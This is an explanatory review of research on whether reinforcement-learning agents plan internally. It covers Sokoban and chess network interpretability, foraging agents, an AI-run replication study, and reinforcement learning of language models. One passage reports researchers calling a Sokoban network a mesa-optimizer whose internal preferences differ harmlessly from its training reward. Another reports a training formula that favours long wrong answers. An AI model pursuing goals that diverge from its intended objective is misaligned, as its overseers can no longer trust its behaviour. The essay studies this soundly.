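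Extra time would help a planner, but it would also help a network that needs several rounds to take in the layout before its stored responses work properly. At the start of a level its memory is empty, and information has to spread from square to square. The choice of levels also favours agents that use their memory for any purpose, because Guez and colleagues built the medium-difficulty set from levels that a small DRC failed to solve in ten attempts with its memory wiped before every move.

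Taufeeque and colleagues looked at the levels that their agent solved only with six extra steps. Without the extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early, which often blocked the rest of the puzzle. The extra steps also helped more on levels with longer solutions. Both findings fit planning better than a general warm-up, which should help about equally on all levels. However, the number of extra steps a level required was only weakly related to how many positions a standard search program had to examine, so if the network searches, it probably does so differently.

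A cleaner test would use pairs of levels that look the same around the agent and the nearest box. In one level of each pair, a distant wall would make it unsolvable after the obvious first push. If the network works out the consequences of a push, extra time should help it avoid that push, and it should need more time when the wall is further along the route. If extra time only warms up the network, it would improve play in both levels. The layouts would have to be very unlike those in training, because the agent sees the whole board and could have stored a response to a particular arrangement of walls.

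### Pacing

Taufeeque and colleagues also found that their agent sometimes takes extra time on its own, by walking in a small loop without touching a box. These loops seem wasteful, because in their version of the game the agent loses 0.1 points for every step. They counted 13,702 such loops on medium-difficulty levels, and most began in the first five steps.

An obvious explanation is that the agent dithers between two routes, and sometimes it probably does. In a toy level with one box and two equally good paths, it took three steps to the right, came back and went left. But three experiments suggest that most of the loops buy time:

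- When the researchers forced the agent to wait for six steps at the start, about 75% of the early loops disappeared.
- When they replaced a loop with a forced wait of the same length, the agent then followed the same path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.
- When they retrained the agent with an option to stand still at a lower cost than walking, it stood still more, while the total time it spent looping or standing still stayed roughly constant.

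The retraining is the best evidence against dithering, because an agent that stands still isn't switching between routes. But as a side effect, the share of levels solved fell from 70% to 60% across the retrained versions. Taufeeque and colleagues call these figures similar, but the loss seems substantial to me.

Training would favour pacing because a four-step loop loses the agent 0.4 points, while a fatal push forfeits the 10 points for finishing. Pacing is therefore a by-product of the penalties and the irreversible moves, and it is also useful. Taufeeque and colleagues call it deliberate. The experiments support this if "deliberate" means that the agent gains from the delay, but not if it means that the agent has decided to stop and think.

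They also don't show what the network computes while the agent paces. A network would also gain from pacing if its stored responses took several rounds to settle. The paired levels could help here as well. An agent that pauses because a push might be fatal should pace more in the level where the distant wall makes the push fatal, while an agent with a fixed opening habit would pace equally in both. To find out what happens during the pause, researchers have to examine the network itself, as *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does with probes and interventions.

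### Foraging without a map

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that have to remember what they can't see, unlike agents in Sokoban, where the whole puzzle is in view. The environment, ForageWorld, is a 96-by-96 grid with a new layout every episode. The agent sees only the 9-by-11 area around it, and has to eat cows, drink from lakes, sleep and avoid predators. Cows appear at fixed places and wander off, and the agent can use up the local supply, so it has to move on and come back later.

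The reward at each step is

0.1 × (1 + sign(health − 5) + sign(food − 5) + sign(drink − 5) + sign(energy − 5))

where each sign is +1 above the threshold of 5 and −1 below it. An agent with all four levels above 5 earns 0.5, and one with a single level below earns 0.3. Nothing in the formula rewards exploring or returning to a place.

The main agents had a recurrent network with 512 memory units and no world model, and trained for three billion steps. In a new arena, they first walked in widening loops around their starting point, rather like ants searching for their nest or bees on their first flights from the hive. Later they returned to food patches by fairly direct routes. Early in training they had mostly stayed near the start, until their behaviour changed abruptly at around round 20,000. The study's default settings also schedule the removal of many network connections at round 20,000,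 so it would be worth checking whether the change happens at the same point when no connections are removed.

To find out what guided the return visits, Simmons-Edler and colleagues went back 50 steps before each time an agent ate and compared the patch it went to with others it could have chosen. They fitted a regression to 7,978 of these decisions by five agents. The agents favoured patches they had visited recently and patches where they had seen more cows. They had weaker tendencies to avoid patches with a history of predators and to prefer patches where they had been less certain of their own position. Nearby water did not affect their choices.

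These preferences are statistically clear, but they explain only a little of the behaviour. The published figures imply that the regression typically gave the actual outcome a probability of about 53%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The regression also leaves out distance. A recently visited patch is usually close, so the strongest preference may be mostly for nearby patches. And since every decision ends with the agent eating a cow, an agent that wandered about and ate any cow it came across would also seem to choose nearby patches with many cows. Running the same regression on such an agent would show how much of the pattern requires memory.

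An ablation gives better evidence for memory, since agents without a recurrent network often got stuck in local loops and died much sooner. But an agent can use memory without planning. A rule such as "when hungry, go back to the last place with plenty of cows, unless there were predators" would produce direct return visits and most of the preferences in the regression.

*What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) describes a much simpler task with two levers, only one of which gives a reward. Recurrent agents try a lever at random and then stick to the rewarded one, which could look like experimenting and learning. Another agent was built so that it could only keep track of which of the two situations it was in, and it behaved the same way and earned the same average reward. The return visits in ForageWorld may likewise need only a record of where the food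 is and a stored response to it.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues conclude that model-free agents can show "structured, planning-like behavior" without a world model, and "planning-like" is a fair description. They also argue that the agents' memory supports planning, because a simple decoder could read an agent's position up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and future from its network activity. But they had trained these agents to predict their own position as an extra task. In agents trained without that task, the decoder did no better than chance. These agents did worse in large arenas, but their movement patterns changed little, so they could explore and return without the information the decoder read. An agent's future position can also be predictable from its present one just because the agent moves in regular patterns.

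Both the exploration and the return visits would be fairly easy to test further. An experimenter could show the agent one side of the arena, then move it back to the start with its memory intact. If the widening loops are a fixed routine, the agent will cover that side again, but an agent that explores to fill gaps in its knowledge should go to the other side first. To test the return visits, the experimenter could let the agent find a new wall that blocks its usual route to a good patch, then move it back to a place where it can't see the wall. An agent that follows the stored rule would walk towards the patch until it met the wall again, while an agent that planned could immediately take a detour it had never walked before.

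## Planning judged from inside the network

If an agent immediately took an unfamiliar detour, that would be hard to explain without planning, but its behaviour wouldn't show how it found the detour. To learn that, researchers have to look for a plan in the network's internal activity and then check whether the agent acts on it. The most thorough work of this kind is on the DRC, the Sokoban-playing network that Guez and colleagues designed. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC and concluded that it plans.

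### Three conditions for planning

Researchers have usually said that an agent plans at decision time if it consults an explicit model of its environment and takes the action with the best predicted long-term result. A model-free agent can't plan by that definition, because it has no explicit model. Bush and colleagues drop the requirement for a model but keep the prediction. They treat a plan as a sequence of possible future actions, and they count an agent as planning if it meets three conditions:

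- It forms plans.
- It evaluates them by predicting their consequences.
- The plans influence what it does.

A network can meet some of these conditions without the others. Suppose a network works out a route to the nearest target and always follows it. It forms plans and acts on them, but never evaluates them. A network fails the third condition if its activity contains a good route that has no effect on its moves. A network that has only a stored response for every kind of position fails all three, however well it plays.

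### Reading future moves from the network's memory

Bush and colleagues began with a guess about what a Sokoban plan would contain. They chose two pieces of information about each square of the board, which they call concepts. One is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square. The other is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each concept has five values: up, down, left, right and never. Over the whole board, these values trace the routes the agent and the boxes will take. The correct values depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could fill them in only after each episode ended.

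They then trained linear probes to read these values from the network's memory. A linear probe gives each possible value k a score

lₖ = wₖ · g

where g is the list of numbers that a layer of the network holds for the square, wₖ is an equally long list of weights, and the dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results. The value with the highest score is the probe's answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a layer held only two numbers per square, that the weights for "left" were (2, −1), and that those for "never" were (−1, 2). If the square's activity is (0.5, 1), "left" scores 0 and "never" scores 1.5, so the probe answers "never".

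The real layers hold 32 numbers per square, so a probe that takes one square as input has 5 × 32 = 160 weights. That is too simple to work out a route by itself, so if the probe can predict the agent's future moves, the network must already have computed most of the route.

The agent never visits many of the squares, so a probe could be right most of the time by always predicting "never". Bush and colleagues therefore used macro F1, which scores each of the five values separately, penalises both misses and false alarms, and averages the results. If 80% of squares were "never", this probe would have an accuracy of 80% but a macro F1 of only about 0.18.

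The probes did far better than baseline probes given only the board. Giving a probe the memory from the three-by-three patch around a square, instead of from that square alone, hardly helped, so the network seems to store each part of the plan at the square it concerns.

However, this baseline is easy to beat. The baseline probes received only one square of the board or a small patch, while the network's memory for that square already reflects the rest of the board. Any network that had processed the whole layout might beat the baseline. Sokoban also involves no chance, and a trained agent plays fairly consistently, so the layout largely determines what the agent will do. A network that only stored responses could therefore have activations that correlate with future pushes, just as an agent in ForageWorld could have a predictable future position without planning a route.

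A test by Bush and colleagues makes this explanation less likely. They gave the network levels without an agent, so there was no future behaviour to predict. In their examples, the probes still decoded routes from boxes to targets. In some of these levels the routes disappeared many steps later, which the researchers can't explain. A network that stored only the next move for each situation would be unlikely to produce whole routes in these levels.

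### Plans that improve with time

Bush and colleagues also made the agent wait for five steps at the start of each of 1,000 episodes. The network runs three rounds of computation per step, so the wait gave it 15 extra rounds. After each round, they used the probes to read the plan and compared it with what the agent then did. The match improved over the 15 rounds in all three layers. We would expect this if the network builds its plan gradually, although a general warm-up could have the same effect.

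Another experiment separates these explanations better. It used 80 hand-made levels for each of four corridor lengths, from 2 squares to 14. Each corridor has a box and a target at its far end and a second target at its entrance. The agent starts beside another box, which it can push straight onto the entrance target. That push fills a target but blocks the corridor, making the level unsolvable. With the shortest corridor, the agent solved at least half of the levels without any waiting steps. For the three longer lengths, it needed one, two and three waiting steps respectively to solve at least half.

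A general warm-up doesn't easily explain this, because the time the agent needed depended on how far away the relevant box was. The first push therefore depended on a distant consequence. The probes also show a route growing backwards from the far end of the corridor. When it reached the entrance, the plan changed, and the agent pushed the nearby box out of the way instead. The timing alone doesn't prove that the network was extending a route, because the DRC passes information from square to square, so any signal takes longer to travel down a longer corridor. The evidence that the signal was a route comes from the decoded pictures, and Bush and colleagues show only five of these.

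### Steering the agent onto a longer route

A probe can find information that the agent never uses. To test whether the agent uses its apparent plan, Bush and colleagues changed the plan and watched what happened. They did this by adding a probe's weights for the desired value to the network's activity at a chosen square:

g′ = g + wₖ

In the invented example, adding the weights for "left" changes the activity from (0.5, 1) to (2.5, 0). The score for "left" rises to 5 and the score for "never" falls to −2.5. Adding the probe's own weights is bound to change its answer, so the experiment is informative only because the researchers then look at the agent's behaviour.

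The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short route or a long one, and 200 in which it could push a box to a target by a short route or a long one. Without interference, the agent chose the short route. The researchers added the vector for "never" to every square of the short route at every step. They also added the vector for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long route until the agent had used that square. They counted an attempt as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with random vectors of similar size.

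| Layer changed | Agent's path: probe vectors | Agent's path: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The 80.6% is better evidence than the more striking 98.8%. For the agent's path at the third layer, the results with random vectors had a standard deviation of 38 points across five attempts, so at least one set of random vectors must have worked in well over half of the levels. Perhaps any disturbance that puts the agent off the short path will often send it down the long one, since there is no other route. At the same layer, random vectors almost never made the agent push a box the long way round, so success with the box required the right vectors. At the first two layers, random vectors worked in about 31% of cases,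 so the evidence from those layers is weaker.

The agent's turn onto the long route does not by itself show planning. The researchers had marked one route as closed and the other with a direction to follow, so an agent that responded only to the mark on the next square would also have turned. But they marked only the first square of the long route, and the agent had to find the rest by itself. In the examples they show, the plan decoded after four steps had switched to the long route, including squares they had not edited, as it should if the network builds a new plan around the altered part.

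### When the plans appear in training

If the agent uses these plans when it gets extra time, the plans and the benefit from extra time should appear together in training. Bush and colleagues saved a checkpoint every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. For each one, they measured how well probes could read the two concepts and how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels the agent solved when it waited five steps before acting. The two measures were strongly correlated, and the agent began to benefit reliably from waiting only once the plans in its final layer were fairly well formed.

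The correlation is weaker evidence than the steering, because most of an agent's abilities improve early in training and so would correlate with each other. Erasing the two concepts from a trained network and testing whether waiting still helped would be more convincing.

### How the network builds a route

Probes can show that a plan is present, but not how the network made it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues partly explained this by examining the weights of a separately trained DRC. Its three layers each have 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square of the board. The researchers inspected all 96 channels and found that 59 record parts of a plan, which they call *path channels*. One path channel, for example, is strongly active at a square if a box there will later move right. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves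 and others cover later ones, so the network can store two different pushes planned for the same square at different times.

To check these labels, the researchers stopped some channels from carrying information from one step to the next. Doing this to the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing it to the other 37 channels lowered the share by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly picked path channels lowered it by 41.3%. The path channels therefore matter much more, but the others have some effect.

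The network builds a route with kernels, which are small grids of weights applied identically at every square. Some kernels activate the path channels next to boxes and targets. Others extend the route. One copies activity in a "push right" channel to the next square on the right, where the box will be after the push, so a route grows forwards from a box. Another copies the activity to the left, so a route grows backwards from a target. Different kernels make the route turn by passing activity from one direction's channel to another's. These have smaller weights, so a route usually continues straight until something stops it.

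These kernels encode where a box ends up after a push. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as part of a transition model, a component that predicts what an action will do. The DRC is still model-free in the usual sense, because nobody built such a component into it, but training produced part of one.

Walls and other obstacles put negative values into the path channels. These values stop a route from growing through a wall. The extension kernels also carry them back along the route, erasing it square by square until another route can replace it. In one large level, a route ran up to a wall, shrank back to an earlier junction and then grew in another direction. When the researchers forced the negative values at the wall to be positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall. They repeated this kind of intervention in 512 levels, at places where a planned step had suddenly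 weakened. It prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for the long-term channels but only 48.9% for the short-term ones, where negative values also have other functions.

If two routes for the same box survive, the short-term channels for different directions suppress one another at each square, so a slight advantage for one route soon becomes decisive. In a level with two equally good routes, removing the kernels that connected the two directions left both routes active. This competition appeared after about 19 million of the network's 2 billion training steps, well within the 50 million that Bush and colleagues examined in theirs. Taufeeque and colleagues also found path channels, extension kernels and competition between directions in four more training runs.

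The researchers used this account to improve the network without further training. The network failed on boards much larger than those it had trained on because its planned routes faded before they could connect. On one type of zigzag level, it could solve boards of up to 15 by 15 squares. Making the weights that update its memory 20% stronger raised the limit to 25 by 25. The researchers would have been unlikely to find such a specific repair from a vague or mistaken account.

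Their results also support part of the objection to probes. The researchers tried to change the agent's action at 10,000 moments in play. Changing the path channels for boxes worked in 86.3% of cases, and using a probe worked in 82.5%. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes had mixed the channels that control behaviour with others that merely correlate with it. A probe's predictive accuracy therefore does not reliably show how much of the information it reads is used by the agent.

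### How much evaluation is there?

The second condition, evaluation, has the least direct support in the work of Bush and colleagues. They show five examples in which the network first plans a short route that can't work and then replaces it with a longer one. In five others, it assigns two boxes to one target and then sends one of them elsewhere. When they added a wall partway through an episode to block a planned route, the network planned a way around it in all five examples. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the network changed its plan to use it in three of five examples.

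These examples come from levels that the researchers designed for clarity, so they don't show how often the same thing happens in ordinary play. The captions say that the agent "realizes" a plan won't work, but the pictures show only one set of arrows replacing another. The work on kernels is more convincing because it identifies a process that erases impossible routes and measures the effect of disabling it.

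The same work suggests that the network evaluates routes in quite a basic way. Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two half-built routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one needed two, it chose the shorter one. It seems to prefer whichever route connects first and most strongly, without comparing their lengths, even though it loses 0.1 points per step. Short routes normally connect first, so this heuristic usually picks the right one.

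The network therefore predicts whether a route is possible but apparently not how much reward it will bring. The DRC arguably still meets the second condition, evaluation, in the same limited way as a standard computer search that explores outwards one step at a time. Such a search also returns the first route it completes, and finds the shortest one without comparing lengths. Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the DRC a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. They note that its internal preferences differ from the reward it trained on, though harmlessly in this case.

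Their account is also incomplete, because it doesn't explain how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another. Moving the agent or an obstacle by one square can also change the chosen plan for no apparent reason, so the network probably relies on further heuristics that nobody has identified.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Sokoban suits the DRC unusually well because the network's memory has the same layout as the board. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for something similar in a very different network, the one used by the chess program Leela Chess Zero. The program normally combines this network with a search through possible continuations. The researchers switched off the search and studied only the network, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that chooses a move in a single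 pass.

The researchers needed chess positions that are hard to solve without looking ahead. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one didn't. Counting each player's turn as one move, the network chooses the first move, the opponent replies with the second, and the network plays the third. A good player would usually have the third move in mind before making the first.

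The main test was activation patching. The researchers made a small change to the board, such as adding a piece, that altered the best move, and recorded the network's activity. They then ran the network on the original board but replaced its activity at one square, in one layer, with the activity from the altered board. If the chosen move became much less likely, that square held important information.

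The square where the *third* move would land was unusually important. Replacing its activity in one of the middle layers lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third moves, the largest effect among the remaining 61 squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

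They also found a component that often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's landing square. Cutting the connection between these two squares usually had a larger effect than cutting the component's other 4,095 connections together. A probe could predict where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. The untrained copy is a better baseline than the board alone because it also mixes information from all the squares.

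According to Jenner and colleagues, however, the network was trained by supervised learning to match the results of searches by an earlier version of the program. It therefore learned from a planner, whereas the DRC learned only from reward. Guez and colleagues had asked whether a network that copies a planner should count as planning. This network at least represents future moves and uses those representations.

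Jenner and colleagues claim that the network looks ahead but not that it searches, because they followed one line of play and did not test whether the network compares several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested this with 609 puzzles that have an alternative line. Disrupting the squares that mattered for one line often led the network to choose the other, which suggests that it had considered both. Cruz also found signs that the network looks ahead to the fifth and seventh moves, though a probe could read the seventh only with low accuracy. The effects depended heavily on the type of position, for example on whether the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. Probes could also read the opponent's replies, but patching the squares of those replies had no significant direct effect when they differed from the squares of the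 player's own moves, so the network may use this information indirectly or not at all.

### When look-ahead loses the argument

A plan can influence an agent's choice without deciding it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move the same chess network would have output if it had stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, an intermediate layer gave the correct move, but the final output was a different one. Some of these positions were checkmates in two.

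Sandmann and colleagues repeated the tests for look-ahead on 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles. The future moves were still present in the network's activity and still affected the probability of the correct first move. But the last layers favoured safer play, and 87% of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice. When the researchers adjusted a late layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

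They conclude that a learned preference for safety had overridden the look-ahead. The steering supports this, but its effect isn't very specific. In a separate, general set of puzzles, the same adjustment let the network solve 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. Across that whole set, the network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. The adjustment seems to make the network play more boldly in general, which tends to help in chess puzzles.

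Still, patching and steering can show that a plan has some influence on the agent's actions, but not how often it determines them. In the Sokoban experiments, the agent followed the altered plans in most of the hand-made levels, but we can't tell from this how often some habit overrides its own plans in ordinary levels.

### AI researchers repeat the Sokoban study

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) tested whether AI systems could rediscover the results of Bush and colleagues. In their system, Station, six AI agents built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google choose their own research directions, run experiments and publish papers for each other. Du and Chung gave them a trained Sokoban player and asked whether model-free agents form internal plans and how such plans guide behaviour. The AI agents had no access to the internet or the original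 paper.

Before the experiment, Du and Chung divided the paper's main results into 11 findings. A finding counted as recovered only if the final report stated something equivalent and gave evidence for it. Over three runs, Station recovered an average of 8.33 of the 11. It recovered 99% of the findings about probes, 64% of those about how plans form and 61% of those about interventions.

The AI researchers failed to discover that the network plans forwards from boxes and backwards from targets at the same time. This was one of four findings about how plans form, so they must have recovered the other three about 85% of the time. Those three are that plans improve over successive rounds of computation, that the network revises bad plans, and that it extends several routes in parallel. Taufeeque and colleagues provide good support for the missed finding, as they found separate kernels for the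 two directions.

Station's results support the earlier study only to a limited extent. They show that researchers who start from the question and the trained agent can find similar representations and, in many cases, use them to steer the agent. But the scoring measured agreement with the original paper, so a sound experiment that contradicted the paper would have counted as a missed finding, not as evidence against it. The second half of the research question also assumes that plans exist. Du and Chung acknowledge that some of the AI models may have seen the paper in training, since it came out in April 2025 and the models' knowledge cutoffs range from January 2025 to January 2026.

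The teams also overlap. Stephen Chung is an author of both the Station paper and the original study, and Adrià Garriga-Alonso worked on both the original study and the path-channel analysis. The path-channel analysis is still the stronger confirmation because it used different networks and a different method.

Other AI research systems did much worse on the same task, recovering 6% to 19% of the findings. Du and Chung attribute this partly to a poor initial choice of what to probe for. Human researchers face the same risk, because a probe can detect only the information someone thought to look for. A failed search for a plan is therefore weak evidence that the agent has none.

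### Beyond Sokoban

Choosing what to probe for was fairly easy in Sokoban because the board is a grid, every rule concerns neighbouring squares, and the network has a separate set of numbers for each square. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in DRCs of other sizes and in a different type of network that plays Sokoban, along with preliminary results for a DRC in a small version of Pac-Man. They say it remains an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

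XLand's agents are much closer to that general case, but nobody has tested them in this way. They see a 3D world in first person, and their memory has no square that corresponds to a particular ledge or slab. To find out whether the agent in the ramp episode had a plan, researchers would first have to guess how its network might represent "this slab will lie against that ledge". They would then have to find that representation in the network's activity before the throw, and change it to see whether the agent throws the slab somewhere else.

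## Planning and teamwork in language models trained by reinforcement learning

The language models of late 2026 can complete long tasks with many steps, such as writing and fixing large programs, but researchers disagree about where this ability comes from. Reinforcement learning may have created it, strengthened something the models had already learned from text, or merely rewarded writing that resembles careful thought.

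A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text, and the result is called a *base model*. Reinforcement learning then treats each token as an action. In maths and programming, a program can check the answer and give a reward of 1 if it is correct or 0 if it is not. The base model has already learned from many worked solutions, so a behaviour that people notice after reinforcement learning may have come from pretraining.

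A popular method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has the model write several answers to the same question and gives answer i the weight

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive weight more likely and those with a negative weight less likely. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct one gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, they score the same, and the model learns nothing from that question.

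### "Aha moments"

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained directly from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base. DeepSeek rewarded the model only for correct final answers and for keeping to a required format. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer, and at one point in training the word "wait" suddenly became much more common. Partway through one solution, the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back to the start of the problem. DeepSeek presented this as self-reflection that had developed without anyone teaching it. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the company later cut back the anthropomorphic language in response to peer reviewers.

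Training had not specifically rewarded rechecking, so it would count as emergent if reinforcement learning had produced it. To test this, researchers can look for rechecking in the base model. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-V3-Base 500 maths questions and found a fair amount of self-reflection, including the words "aha" and "wait". R1-Zero reflected more often, but its responses with self-reflection were not necessarily more accurate. Reinforcement learning had therefore made an existing behaviour more frequent.

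Liu and colleagues also found another possible cause of the growing length. GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens, so each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a wrong answer of 100 tokens. This favours long wrong answers over short ones, whether or not the extra text is useful. When the researchers removed this division and another bias in the formula, wrong answers stopped getting steadily longer. Some of R1-Zero's extra "thinking time" may therefore have been a by-product of the formula.

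*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traced the word "wait" through the training of many open models. In 18 reinforcement learning runs from base models that hardly used the word, accuracy on a set of maths problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of them the word still appeared less than once per 20,000 tokens. The word usually came from training data. In the model OLMo-3, its frequency rose a hundredfold during a late stage of pretraining, when the developers added examples of written-out reasoning. Reinforcement learning then more than doubled that frequency.

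In another experiment, Kou and colleagues taught a small model to write "wait" by training it on 512 example solutions. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model had stopped writing the word and its accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%, so it evidently didn't need the word to improve.

A model can reconsider without writing "wait", though, and the word sometimes reflects real reconsideration. Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3 partial solutions, some with an added arithmetic error, and recorded whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences. Before reinforcement learning, it followed 47.1% of the flawed solutions and 19.9% of the sound ones. Afterwards, the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%. The model raised more false alarms after training, but its use of "wait" also distinguished flawed solutions from sound ones more reliably, which we wouldn't expect if training had rewarded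 only the appearance of self-correction.

It is harder to establish whether changing approach helps. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined over a million answers, mostly from small models during reinforcement learning. An automated judge found a change of approach in 6.3% of them. On maths problems, the smallest model was right in 14.4% of the answers where it changed approach and 32.7% of those where it did not.

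This doesn't show that changing course does harm, because a model may do it mainly when a problem is hard or an attempt is already failing. Comparing answers to the same problem reduced the gap from 18 points to about 8, and attempts that had already gone wrong could explain the rest. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro had the model try again with an added instruction to reconsider, its accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Having it try again with a neutral sentence instead would show how much of that gain came from the instruction. Reinforcement learning had improved these models' maths scores by only 4 to 8 points, so the study is weak evidence about models with much heavier training.

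### Success within k attempts

Suppose a model solves a certain problem with probability p on each attempt. The chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds, known as pass@k, is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem on 2% of independent attempts has about an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). If reinforcement learning then raises its success rate on the first attempt to 60%, the model may only have learned to produce its existing solutions more often. It has gained a capability in the sense that it can now solve the problem more reliably, but it need not have learned a new way of solving it.

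Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this measure in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* to compare base models with their trained versions on maths, programming and visual problems. In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
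|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Success on the first attempt nearly tripled on the new problems, but success within 256 attempts fell. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the same base model solved 23 at least once, and a version that another team had trained solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning made the models better at finding solutions they could already reach, but reduced the number of solutions they could reach. Models trained to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning did better than their base model at every number of attempts.

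With so many attempts, a model can get the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had at least one valid solution for five of the six AIME problems they could judge, and the trained model had one for four of the six. The pattern was similar in programming, where guessing almost never works.

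The evidence against a large gain from reinforcement learning is stronger than the evidence for a loss. Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, and after 150 steps, models trained with three of them solved slightly more problems within 256 attempts than the base model did. *What Broke & Why* also reports a loss after reinforcement learning, with the share of problems solved within 64 attempts falling from 66.7% to 63.3%, but its test had only 30 problems, so the difference is a single problem.

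In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Yang (2026) re-examined nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. For each, Yang looked for statistical evidence that the trained model was ahead of its base model after a few attempts and behind after many. Only one narrowly met this standard, and none did after Yang corrected for the number of comparisons. Limits on answer length also distorted the results. One base model reached an 8,000-token limit in 30.6% of its answers, compared with 12.2% for its trained version.

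Yang then raised the limit to 32,000 tokens and used 1,060 competition problems, excluding any that overlapped with one model's training set. Two small models fell behind their base model at somewhere between 11 and 63 attempts per problem, but two larger ones showed no clear loss. The losses came from the 2 to 3% of problems on which a trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. Most other hard problems had become easier. For example, the base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, one model solved the first in 105 of 128 attempts and the second in none.

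### Rewards that carry no information

Researchers can use random rewards as a baseline for training, much as they use random actions as a baseline for an agent's score. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards unrelated to its answers. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 math problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 with rewards for correct answers. Rewarding *wrong* answers raised it by 24.1 points. These spurious rewards often did not improve models from the Llama and OLMo families.

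Shao and colleagues trace the gain to a behaviour learned in pretraining. Qwen's maths models often write a small computer program as part of their reasoning, without running it, and answers that include such a program are more often correct. Training with uninformative rewards increased the share of these answers from 65% to over 90%.

Random rewards can strengthen a habit because GRPO limits how much a token's probability can change in one update. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 5% can rise only to 6%. For a token with a probability of 90%, the limit on increases has no effect, because it would be 108% and a probability can't exceed 100%. Over many updates, this difference can favour whatever the model already tends to write.

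Other researchers suspect memorisation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the result and attributed it to test problems that had leaked into Qwen's training data. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest of a MATH-500 problem from its first 60% in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. The gains from random rewards also largely vanished on the 2025 AIME. A third explanation is that bad rewards harm stronger models less. The review considers the question open because the studies differ in prompts, models and training settings.

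As a control, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints from different points in OLMo-2's pretraining on exactly the same answers with the same random rewards, and the results still differed. The difference must therefore come from what each checkpoint had already learned.

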